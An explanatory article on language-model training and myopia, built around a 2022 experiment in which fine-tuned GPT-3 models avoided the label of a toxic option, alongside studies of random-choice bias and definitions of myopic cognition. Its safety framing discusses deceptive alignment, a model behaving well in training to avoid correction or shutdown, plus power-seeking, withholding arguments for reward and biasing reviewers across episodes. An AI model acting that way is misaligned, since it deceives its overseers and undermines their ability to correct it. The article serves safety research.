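# Can myopic training explain why a language model seems to look ahead?

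## How a language model is trained to choose its next token

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write by repeatedly calculating these probabilities, picking a piece, and adding it to the end of the text. Nothing in this process obviously requires the program to work out what will come later in a sentence. Yet some trained models give a lower probability to a harmless piece of text when something unpleasant would come after it, which looks a lot like planning. To judge whether it is planning, we need to know how training produces the probabilities.

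### Tokens, logits and log-odds

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Everything that stands before the next token is its context, which includes the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written of its answer (the completion). Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a text of three tokens:

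P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any kind of writing, including writing that took foresight to compose. So we can infer very little about how a model computes each token from the fact that it emits them one at a time.

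The last step of that calculation produces one raw number per token, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. Now take a prompt that offers two answers under the labels "A" and "B". The natural measure of a lean between the two labels is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

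log-odds of B against A = ln( P(B) / P(A) ) = logit(B) − logit(A)

The sum in the denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels, leaving only the difference in logits. A 50:50 split has log-odds of ln 1 = 0. A 90:10 split in favour of B has log-odds of ln 9, about 2.2, and the same split in favour of A has log-odds of about −2.2. Probability on other tokens doesn't affect this measure. If a model puts 36% of its probability on B, 4% on A and 60% on other ways of starting the answer, the log-odds are still about 2.2.

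### Learning from text that already exists

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of existing text, most of it from the web. At each position, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears there. A probability of 0.9 for that token gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3.

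The program then lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, it calculates how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step pushes the true token's logit up, and pushes harder the less probable the model had made that token. It pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. Over many texts, these pushes balance out when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If "A" follows a certain kind of context 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7. Training on fixed text, with a loss at each position for predicting the next token, is called next-token training.

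During next-token training the model never continues from its own guesses. Suppose a training text gives "B" as the answer to some question, and the model had put 95% on "A" and 5% on "B". The loss at that position is about 3.0, which is heavy. But at the next position the context still contains "B", because that is what the text contains, and the model's bad guess has vanished without trace. The name for this arrangement is teacher forcing. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal definition, training on a prompt p with the true response r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on looks for the parameters that maximise the average of

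ln P(r₁ | p) + ln P(r₂ | p, r₁) + ln P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂) + …

with true tokens behind every bar. When the finished model writes for a user, its own earlier output takes their place.

Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing teacher forcing from generation, where the model reads its own output, partly because errors have different effects in each. If a model has a 1% chance of generating a wrong token at each step, more than 86% of its 200-token answers will contain a mistake. Under teacher forcing, a wrong guess doesn't affect the context for the next one, because the model always reads the correct preceding tokens.

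Under teacher forcing, a model's choice of token has no effect on the text that follows. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that this is because the training text exists before the model predicts any of it. Next-token training on human text therefore gives a model no incentive to favour a token because it would make the later text more pleasant or easier to predict.

### Three ways of changing a pretrained model

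A freshly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always help the user. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further, using some methods that score single tokens and others that score whole answers.

**Supervised fine-tuning** is next-token training on demonstrations. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 training prompts at this stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Lambert notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually exclude the prompt from it so that the model learns to predict answers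 rather than users' messages. The loss scores each prediction only against the corresponding token in the demonstration, and nobody rates text that the model has written.

**Filtered fine-tuning**, commonly called rejection sampling, does involve such ratings. The model or another model writes many candidate answers, people or a scoring program rate them, and developers run next-token training on the best ones. *Llama 2* (2023), a report on a family of open models from Meta, describes a typical version in which developers sample several answers to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and fine-tune the model on it as if it were a demonstration. Meta used this method without any reinforcement learning for the earlier versions of its chat model, and later used the two in sequence.

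OpenAI had a variant of filtered fine-tuning called FeedME, which used human demonstrations and model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. For some time, few people outside the company knew this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that the OpenAI model text-davinci-002, whose odd habits its author had spent months discussing as products of reinforcement learning, was trained by a different process, which OpenAI's documentation identified as FeedME. According to a comment on that post, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been through reinforcement learning, filtered fine-tuning could have copied habits that reinforcement learning had created.

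Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describe the method as still standard for training agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. For software repair, developers discard every run whose final repair fails the tests. In the paper's experiments, this raised the rate of solved problems by 2.4%. Keeping the failed runs, but leaving out of the loss the steps that a critic model had judged wrong, raised it by 3.7%.

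Ordinary filtered fine-tuning uses two kinds of score. The rating applies to the whole answer (or the whole run) and determines only whether that text enters the training set. The loss then measures how well the model predicts each token of the text, exactly as in pretraining, without using the rating.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) uses the rating directly. Ouyang and colleagues first had labellers rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number as the score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a gap of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% chance. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a reinforcement learning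 algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

With a whole-completion reward, Lambert writes, training usually treats all the tokens in an answer as parts of one action, with no discount for later tokens. The simplest algorithms give every token the same push up or down, depending on the reward for the whole answer. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, also learns to estimate the expected reward and compares results with that estimate. In both cases, unlike in teacher forcing, each token the model generates becomes part of the context for later tokens, and an early token can gain or lose probability because of what came after it.

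A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that optimises hard against it will find answers that it overrates. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Ouyang and colleagues maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the probability under the model in training, and π₀ the probability under the supervised fine-tuned model from which it started. Averaged over the answers that the new model writes, the logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the name KL penalty. The constant β sets its strength. Shifting a single two-way choice from 50:50 to 90:10 costs about 0.37 × β, so the shift pays only if it brings in more reward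 than that.

The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty splits into an amount for each token, although the reward does not. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence, which training uses to update the prior. On this reading, RLHF reweights what the original model might have written, so the original probabilities still matter.

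Real products mix these methods. Even InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage included ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 filtered samples, then more reinforcement learning. We can therefore seldom tell from a finished model which kind of score produced a particular habit.

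### The question

Suppose a prompt labels an insult "A" and a friendly greeting "B", then asks a language model to pick one at random. The next token is just a letter, which is harmless either way, and a fair choice would have log-odds of 0. *Steering Behaviour* (Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment, 2022) reports an experiment of roughly this form, in which several OpenAI models favoured the greeting's letter. If a model avoids a harmless token because of what would follow, we can ask whether its training scores must have depended on what follows, and whether the finished model must plan when it calculates the next token. An answer to one question need not answer the other, but much of the debate relies on the word "myopic", which writers apply to both the training and the calculation.

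Safety researchers ask this question because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model might behave well during training to avoid correction or shutdown, then behave differently once it had the chance. That strategy makes sense only for a system that cares about later outcomes, so Murphy and Kinniment consider such concern a likely precondition for deception and worth testing for before any deception appears. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cautions that a model trained on a short-sighted objective may not be short-sighted itself, so choosing such an objective would not by itself remove the worry.

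## An experiment in which models avoided a harmless label

In October 2022, Murphy and Kinniment entered an experiment in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They hoped to find a model choosing a token because of the text that would come after it, which a myopic model would not do. They knew of no earlier public experiment that tested a machine learning model specifically for myopia. They needed two tokens that are equally harmless in themselves but lead to very different text.

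### The prompt and the measure

In simplified form, the prompt tells the model to choose one of two answers at random. Answer A is a line of swearing and conspiracy theories. Answer B is "Hi, I am here to help". The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model supplies the next token. The real prompts were more complicated because the contest had its own format, but Murphy and Kinniment describe them as equivalent in function.

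The letters "A" and "B" are neutral tokens that label the answer options, and a reply of just "A" would be a complete answer to the prompt. A model is steering if it shifts probability towards or away from one of these tokens because of the text attached to it.

Murphy and Kinniment looked only at the first token after "Answer:". They compared the log-probabilities of the two labels and averaged the resulting log-odds over 1,088 test prompts, which varied the wording, the pair of answers and their order. A positive average means the model favoured the helpful label.

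The experiment also included 1,122 control prompts, in which both answers were toxic or both were helpful. For these, the measure compares the label of the first option with the label of the second. If a model favors one label just as strongly on the control prompts, the contrast between toxic and helpful text can't be the reason.

### Three models out of four

The experiment covered the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest) and a fine-tuned InstructGPT version of each. All four base models averaged near zero on the test prompts. The fine-tuned versions of ada, babbage and davinci leaned distinctly towards the helpful label on the test prompts but averaged close to zero on the control prompts.

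The exception was text-curie-001, the fine-tuned version of curie. Its average on the test prompts was only slightly higher than on the controls, and not distinctly higher than the base model's. Since curie is the second largest of the four models, steering doesn't consistently rise or fall with size in this experiment.

Murphy and Kinniment call the steering effect noticeable, but they show the averages as bars in two charts and don't give the values in the text. We also can't tell from an average whether a model steered a little on every prompt or a lot on a few of them.

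The error bars on those charts are too narrow. They show the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements, but the prompts were far from independent. Murphy and Kinniment built them by putting about 32 sets of options into about 25 templates. If one insult happens to lower a label's probability a lot, that effect appears in dozens of prompts. In the worst case, where prompts with the same options always give the same result, the 1,088 prompts contain only about 32 independent measurements, and the error bars should be √(1,088 / 32), or nearly six, times as wide. Murphy and Kinniment note the repetition and advise readers to widen the bars somewhat.

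All four fine-tuned models also had slightly negative averages in the controls, where one would expect values scattered on both sides of zero. Murphy and Kinniment had no explanation, and noted that zero would fall well within the wider error bars. A slight bias toward one letter or one place in the list is an obvious possible explanation, because the control measure compares the first label with the second.

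### How OpenAI had trained these models

Murphy and Kinniment had reason to expect planning from fine-tuned models but not from base models. They argued that because RLHF rewards the whole completion, it gives a model an incentive to anticipate an unpleasant continuation and avoid the token that leads to it. Their post accordingly calls the fine-tuned models "RLHF models" throughout.

Murphy and Kinniment retract this in a footnote. In late November 2022, about a month after the contest entry, OpenAI published an index of its models, which showed that it had trained most of the models in the experiment with FeedME, its variant of filtered fine-tuning, rather than with reinforcement learning. The index didn't mention text-ada-001, so how that model was trained remained unclear. Murphy and Kinniment kept the label "RLHF" out of habit and convenience.

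Given this footnote, the experiment is not evidence that reinforcement learning makes models look ahead, because it includes no model known to have gone through reinforcement learning. It shows that two models, text-babbage-001 and text-davinci-001, steered after next-token training on selected text. The selection alone can change the probability of an early token, since labels that led to badly rated text drop out of the data.

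FeedME doesn't guarantee steering either. OpenAI trained text-curie-001 in the same way, and it barely steered at all.

### Foresight, or a bad association

At first, Murphy and Kinniment read the result as a sign of foresight. They reasoned that "A" and "B" are neutral, so a model has no reason to avoid "A" unless it takes into account what it would have to write afterwards. The toxic text must have affected the choice somehow, and they assumed it did so because the model anticipated writing it.

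They later realised that the toxic text is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to anticipate it. A model that looks no further than the next token could still assign each token a good or bad value based on the surrounding text, and "A" appears right next to the toxic text.

Murphy and Kinniment only sketch this idea, but a GPT-style model could carry it out. Such a model's computation at each position can use earlier positions but not later ones. When it reaches the label "A" in the list of options, it hasn't yet processed the abusive text, so it can't link the label to the abuse. When it reaches the abusive words, it can use the label before them, so its internal representation of those words can record both that they are abusive and that they belong to A. That representation is available when the model reaches "Answer:" and calculates the next token. If fine-tuning has taught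 the model to lower the logit of any label that belongs to abusive text, the logit of "A" goes down.

Suppose that both labels would have a logit of 5.0 without this effect, and that the association lowers the logit of "A" by 1.5. The log-odds of "B" over "A" are then 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5, so "B" gets about 82% of the probability shared between the two labels. No term in the calculation represents text that comes after the answer.

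A model could plausibly learn this from example answers that people write to prompts offering a decent option and a vile one. People will usually pick the decent option, so next-token training on their answers raises the probability of its label, and everything needed to predict that label is in the prompt. Ordinary multiple-choice tests also depend on linking a letter with the text beside it. A model that correctly answers "B" to a geography question has used the content of option B to choose a letter, and usually no text follows the letter. Steering needs the same skill, except that the model chooses the label of the decent option rather than the correct one.

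If the association explanation is right, the lean should be just as large when the prompt rules out any repetition of the options, for instance by asking for a single letter, because the toxic text still appears beside its label. If the model is instead avoiding a future in which it has to write abuse, the lean should fade, since it would no longer have to write any. Murphy and Kinniment planned a follow-up experiment around this difference. The association explanation also suggests that the lean should weaken when the prompt makes it harder to connect the label with the text, even though the consequences of choosing each letter are the same. For example, the prompt could list the answers first and explain much later which letter belongs to which.

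The original prompts were fairly close to the no-repetition case, since "A" alone would have been a reasonable full reply. This is some evidence for association, but it isn't decisive, because a model could learn to avoid certain labels from training examples in which the full text did follow, and then still avoid them where only a letter is needed. Murphy and Kinniment concluded that their experiment could not show whether the steering was myopic, and that nobody could be certain which rule a model was using without a sophisticated analysis of its internal workings.

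### Favourite letters and favourite places

Language models also favour some option labels regardless of what the options contain. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such biases. A token-level bias favours a particular letter, perhaps because "A" is more common than "D" in English text. A positional bias favours a particular place in the list, such as the last option, which the model has read most recently. When the researchers moved the correct answers through all four places, some models avoided option D. But D was always the last option, so the test couldn't show whether the letter or the place caused this.

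Researchers can test whether a model favors an option's letter or its position by shuffling the letters or removing them. *GYROval* (2026) describes such an experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Shuffling the letters among the positions made little difference. Removing them made GPT-3.5 treat the options in MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, more evenly, with a measure of unevenness falling from 5.5 to 1.0. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the measure fell from 28.7 to 13.7. So the letters seem to be the main cause, although nearly half of Falcon's unevenness remained without them.

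Results differ on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. Llama models tended to put the correct answer under A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under B, and almost every model neglected D. In this task, removing the letters made the bias worse, and models put the correct answer first even more often. A single model's bias can also change direction with the format. In *SCOPE* (2025), OpenAI's ChatGPT models tended to favour the first of four options, but with five options ChatGPT 3.5-turbo switched to the fourth or last. We therefore can't infer from other models which letter text-davinci-001 would have favoured.

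In recent large models these biases are mostly small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then did the same with B, C and D, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst score. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered directly, the gap was 15.3 percentage points, and adding five example questions to the prompt raised it to 56.9. The corresponding gaps for GPT-5.2 were 3.6 and 2.2 points. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 8.1 points when it answered directly and 1.5 when prompted to think step by step. Models that reason at length before answering had almost no gap. The gap could be larger in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step thinking. The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of an answer's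 letter and its place in the list.

I would be wrong to carry these small gaps straight over to a random choice.

A model that knows the right answer to an MMLU question will usually pick it regardless of its position. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba on four models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was roughly 60 to 95%, because near-perfect scores leave too few errors to reveal it. A request to choose at random has no right answer to counteract the bias.

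Murphy and Kinniment's design copes well with a fixed preference for a letter or a place. Write *c* for the effect of content, meaning the lean towards the helpful option wherever it stands, and *b* for the lean towards B simply because it is called B and comes second. If the two effects add up, the log-odds of the helpful label against the toxic one are

helpful option under B: *c* + *b*

helpful option under A: *c* − *b*

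Averaging over the two orders cancels the preference for B and leaves *c*. *Bits or permutations?* describes a correction method, PriDe, that similarly splits a model's prediction into a part due to the options' content and a part due to their labels. It estimates the label part by reordering the options.

Murphy and Kinniment tested multiple orderings, and the controls provide a second check in case the orders were not perfectly balanced. When both options are of the same kind, the effect of content should roughly average out, which leaves *b*, the constant preference for a letter or a place. The control averages were close to zero, so *b* was small and can't explain the steering.

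### Failing to choose at random

The prompts asked for a random choice, and fine-tuned language models are bad at choosing randomly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a coin flip 200 times and got heads in 85% of the replies. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, the model answered 7 in 97% of its replies.

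The same thing happens with option labels. When prompted to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times, and when the percentages were reversed, it answered B all 200 times. With no percentages, it went back to A every time, with a gap of 6.5 between the two logits, or odds of about 665 to 1. GPT-4o could still interpret a distribution correctly. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out 20 draws in a single reply, or to state the probabilities, the results were close to the target.

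Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on a fair coin. Llama-3.1-8B's split went from about 55:45 to 91:9 (log-odds of 0.2 to 2.3), and Mistral-7B's from about 61:39 to 84:16. Mistral is the closer parallel to the 2022 experiment because its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. Evidently, a model can lose its ability to choose evenly without reinforcement learning.

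The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned models saw none, which could have affected the comparison. To control for this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the parameter changes from fine-tuning to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the requested distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of training, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

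Two studies found that fine-tuned models generate random numbers less uniformly than their base models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10 from Llama-3.1 and from each of four fine-tuned versions of it. All four fine-tuned versions overproduced 7, and the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning had the most even distribution among them. The base model also produced 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, which suggests that fine-tuning exaggerated an existing bias. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 usable pairs of base and fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuned model's numbers were less uniform in every pair.

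The failure varies by model and even by language. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 spread its random numbers fairly widely when prompted in English but collapsed completely when prompted in Chinese.

None of this by itself explains why a model would favour the helpful option over the toxic one. But in several recent experiments, models asked to choose at random have made choices that depended on the content of the options. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to choose randomly between A and B, and presented every pair in both orders to rule out a simple preference for a letter. On their scale, 0 is an even choice and 100 means always choosing the same content. One task asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement. Llama-3.1-70B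 scored 92.3, a split of about 96:4 in favour of the man, while gpt-oss-120B scored only 15.2. By default, the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, so the scores don't isolate the first token as the 2022 experiment did.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports perhaps the closest modern counterpart to the option-label experiment. The researchers had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a separate conversation to pick one of two activities "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 picked higher-rated activities more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often it won. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had access to a coin-flipping tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting.

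Whichever activity the model picks, it has nothing unpleasant to write afterwards, so avoidance of toxic text can't explain this bias. Betley and colleagues attribute it to the models' own preferences, though they can't fully rule out that the models were choosing what they predicted would be best for the friends. The result is relevant to the 2022 experiment because it shows that the content of an option can bias a "random" choice even when no option leads to a bad continuation.

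The 2022 controls are much better at detecting a consistent preference for one letter than a failure to choose evenly, because they report average log-odds. Suppose a model puts 99% on A in half of the control prompts and 99% on B in the other half. The log-odds are −4.6 and +4.6, which average to 0, the same result as for a model that always chose evenly. Averaging the absolute values would have revealed the uneven choices.

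Erratic leans of this kind would also cancel out on the test prompts, so they couldn't produce steering on their own, but they could make it look stronger. Suppose the base model has a content effect of 0.1, which is a split of about 52:48 and would hardly show on a chart, and fine-tuning multiplies every lean by ten. The average on the test prompts becomes 1.0, or 73:27, while the controls stay near zero. A large bar could then reflect a general loss of randomness acting on a very slight preference, with no new aversion to toxic text. The experiment can't separate the size of the preference from the amount by which fine-tuning multiplies it, because it measures only their product.

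The controls can't distinguish association from foresight either. When a prompt has two toxic options, both labels appear next to abuse and both lead to abuse, so both explanations predict that a model will choose each label equally often. When one option is toxic and the other is helpful, both explanations predict that it will favour the helpful label. Murphy and Kinniment observed both results in three of their four fine-tuned models.

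## What "myopic" can mean

Association and foresight could each explain the lean towards the helpful label, and the difference between them is usually called myopia, or short-sightedness. But writers on AI safety use the word for several properties, and a language model can have some of them without the others.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted models

A training procedure is myopic if it scores each token choice without counting that choice's effects on what follows. Next-token training on human text is myopic in this sense, since the later text already exists and the model's choices can't change it. A trained model is myopic if its own computation is short-sighted in some way. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted systems would be safe, calls these myopic training and myopic cognition. It argues that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition,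 and adds that it is still unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

*Non-myopia stories* (2023) lists six ways myopic training can produce a far-sighted model, including imitation of far-sighted people and a training bias towards long-term goals. Such a bias could arise because a goal without a time limit can be simpler than one with a limit. For example, "collect coins" is shorter than "collect coins for the next ten minutes and then stop caring about them", and a model that had learned either goal would score equally well in a ten-minute test.

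The foresight can also come from whoever gives the scores. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method designed to stop a system from reaching a high score through a series of steps that its developers never wanted. Training optimises each action only against a human's judgement of whether it is generally good, but that human may think years ahead. If the overseer approves of buying a machine that pays for itself in five years, the system gets full credit on the day of the purchase, and it learns to make long-term investments without being rewarded for their results.

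Far-sighted training can also produce a short-sighted model. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning and give a low score to every answer that contains abuse. On option-label prompts, a model could avoid low scores by working out what it was about to write, but it would do just as well by associating a label with the abuse beside it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the second method may be easier to learn.

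### Three properties of a model

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties that people call myopia.

A model is **cognitively myopic** if it doesn't consider the future at all. This would be a serious handicap, because many tasks require some anticipation.

A model is **value-myopic** if it places no value on later states or rewards. A value-myopic predictor values only the accuracy of its present prediction. It may still calculate what is likely to come later, but only to improve that prediction.

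A model is **consequence-blind** if it chooses its output without regard to how that output changes what comes later. A weather forecaster who gives up some accuracy today to prepare a better forecast for tomorrow isn't value-myopic, but she is still consequence-blind unless she starts seeding clouds to make her forecasts come true. The essay compares consequence-blindness with a proposed rule called Lonely Causal Decision Theory. An agent following this rule assumes that its action has no influence on any other decision, including its own later ones, so it has no reason to set anything up for its future self.

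Consequence-blindness matters for safety because a system that ignores the effects of its actions has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown as a means to something else. According to the essay, this restricts behaviour less than it might seem to, because a consequence-blind system could still want power for its own sake. It could also produce power-seeking text by predicting the words of a power-seeking person.

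Value myopia can also fail to produce myopic behavior. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But suppose the agent knows that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. It can then infer its predecessor's choice from its own. Its total for this episode is 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains, so refraining looks better even though the agent doesn't care about later episodes.

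In another version, the penalty falls on every agent after time step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know what step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has passed step 1,000, its expected penalty is greater than the +1, so it again doesn't press the button. An agent could also refrain because it has the short-sighted goal of not pressing buttons. Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so far-sighted behaviour alone can't prove that an agent values the future.

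### Later tokens and later episodes

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger distinguishes per-step myopia, where a system optimizes only its score for the current step, from per-episode myopia, where it may plan within an episode but not beyond it. An episode is a complete run that training scores as a unit, such as a game or a full answer. A chess program that gives up a pawn to win the game is not per-step myopic, but it is still per-episode myopic if it would never lose one game to win the next.

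Hubinger's proposal involves two models. One predicts what a person will eventually conclude about a question, and the other earns reward for arguments that shift this prediction. If the arguing model is per-step myopic, it should reveal everything that supports its side at once. If it plans across steps, it might reveal its information in tiny pieces to collect more reward. If it plans across episodes, it could become deceptively aligned, which would be much worse.

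Hubinger suspects that per-step myopia is easier to enforce than per-episode myopia. To check for per-step myopia, an inspector only needs to find out whether a system is optimising over several steps at all. To check for per-episode myopia, the inspector has to find out whether that optimisation extends far enough to cross the boundary between episodes.

A language model doesn't have steps in quite this sense, but choosing a token is the nearest equivalent. Murphy and Kinniment tested only for concern about later tokens within the same completion. They credit Aidan O'Gara with the idea of testing across episodes. He would count two pieces of text as part of the same episode if the model used one to generate the other, because both then contribute to the same reward. A model that cared about other episodes might write an answer that biased a reviewer's ratings of answers it hadn't written.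 Murphy and Kinniment would be very surprised to find this in any version of GPT-3. Even if their steering result came from foresight, that foresight would cover only the rest of one short answer.

### Giving up accuracy now for a lower loss later

Murphy and Kinniment call a language model myopic if everything it uses to generate the next token was learned "in service of" lowering the loss on that token. A non-myopic model can have a higher loss on the next token if that lowers the total loss over several tokens.

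The paper illustrates the definition with a thought experiment. A training set contains the word "this" 10,000 times. In 9,999 cases, an ordinary English sentence follows. In the other, the next token is "~!@", followed by a long string of the letter "a", which is extremely easy to predict. If a model given the word "this" produces "~!@", it seems to be worsening its next prediction so that later tokens are easier to predict.

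Suppose the model gives "~!@" a probability of 50% and divides the rest among the ordinary words in the right proportions. In nearly every training example, the true next word now has half the probability it should have, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Nothing later in the example offsets this increase, because the training text continues with the same ordinary sentence whatever the model predicted. But when the model writes its own text, half of its continuations lead to the string of a's, where its loss is almost zero. So giving "~!@" this much probability can lower the total loss only if we measure the loss on text that the model writes itself.

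The definition doesn't specify whether the text is fixed or generated by the model. On fixed text, a model might predict the present token slightly worse because it uses some of its limited computation on later ones. This is a failure of value myopia, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that ordinary language models do it. When generating its own text, a model might choose a token because it leads to easier or more rewarding text, which is a failure of consequence-blindness. Murphy and Kinniment seem to have this second trade-off in mind, since they would be surprised if base GPT-3 steered towards predictable text. Next-token training gives no incentive for that trade-off, and for a perfect predictor of fixed text, greedy and far-sighted prediction are the same.

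One commenter on their post tested the definition with a prompt stating that the AI in the following dialogue never says anything offensive. Any competent next-token predictor would then avoid a label that leads to abuse, since abuse would contradict the prompt, and this would look just like steering. Murphy and Kinniment replied that they would expect this behavior from both myopic and non-myopic models, because the prompt can explain the choice.

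Suppose developers fine-tune a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt. The copy steers, but no instruction in its context explains why. Its internal calculation might be almost the same as before, yet someone who looked only at its behaviour could easily call it non-myopic. The words "in service of" add to the difficulty because they refer to the purpose for which training shaped a calculation, and two models could perform identical calculations but differ in their training history. To know what a finished model does, we need a definition that depends only on the calculation.

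### "A tiger" and "an orangutan"

English speakers have to choose between "a" and "an" before they say the next word, although the choice depends on how that word begins. A model with no information about the next word could only go by how common each article is in general.

In a comment on Murphy and Kinniment's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern described informal trials with GPT-3. One prompt described a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo and stopped just before the article. GPT-3 preferred "a", the correct article for "tiger". When gwern forced it to continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger".

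The second prompt described a clever orange great ape from Indonesia. gwern expected a split of about 95:5 in favour of "a" if the model was using general frequencies, or about 5:95 if it had anticipated "orangutan". The result was 55:45, and the model wrote "orangutan" after either article. gwern's explanation was that many writers do put "a" before "orangutan", including on pages from National Geographic and Wikipedia.

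These trials are suggestive, but there were few of them, and the two prompts differ in several words. A phrase like "clever great ape" might make "an" more likely through ordinary word statistics, without any internal representation of an orangutan. Researchers have since looked for such representations directly.

If GPT-3 did work out the animal first, it wasn't cognitively myopic. gwern took this as evidence against myopia in the sense of modelling nothing beyond the next token. Murphy and Kinniment answered that the model was still myopic in the sense relevant to safety, because inferring "orangutan" helped it predict the article. It would be non-myopic in that sense if it predicted the article less well in order to predict "orangutan" better.

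For example, suppose writers use "an" in this context 45% of the time, and a model gives it 70% because "orangutan" is easier to predict after "an". The model's average loss on the article would be about 0.13 higher than necessary. We can't tell from gwern's trials whether GPT-3 did anything like this, because we don't know how often writers would use "an" after that prompt. A split of 55:45 could be an accurate prediction or a biased one.

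### Predicting a chess move

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses chess to show why next-token training rewards thinking about the future. Suppose a model is reading the record of a game in which a strong player is about to sacrifice her queen to force checkmate three moves later. The model will predict the queen move much better if it can recognise the coming checkmate. It could be using that foresight only to improve its current prediction, so it could still be value-myopic.

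A game in which a beginner is about to blunder can test whether the model is also consequence-blind. The most accurate prediction is the blunder, even though it loses the game. A model that optimized for winning would give too much probability to the better move. One that optimized for predictable text might favour trading queens, since simpler positions tend to have more predictable moves. Neither habit would lower its loss on a game that has already been played. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a similar example, in which a short-sighted system that imitates people would never give someone a simple plan just to make their later actions easier to imitate.

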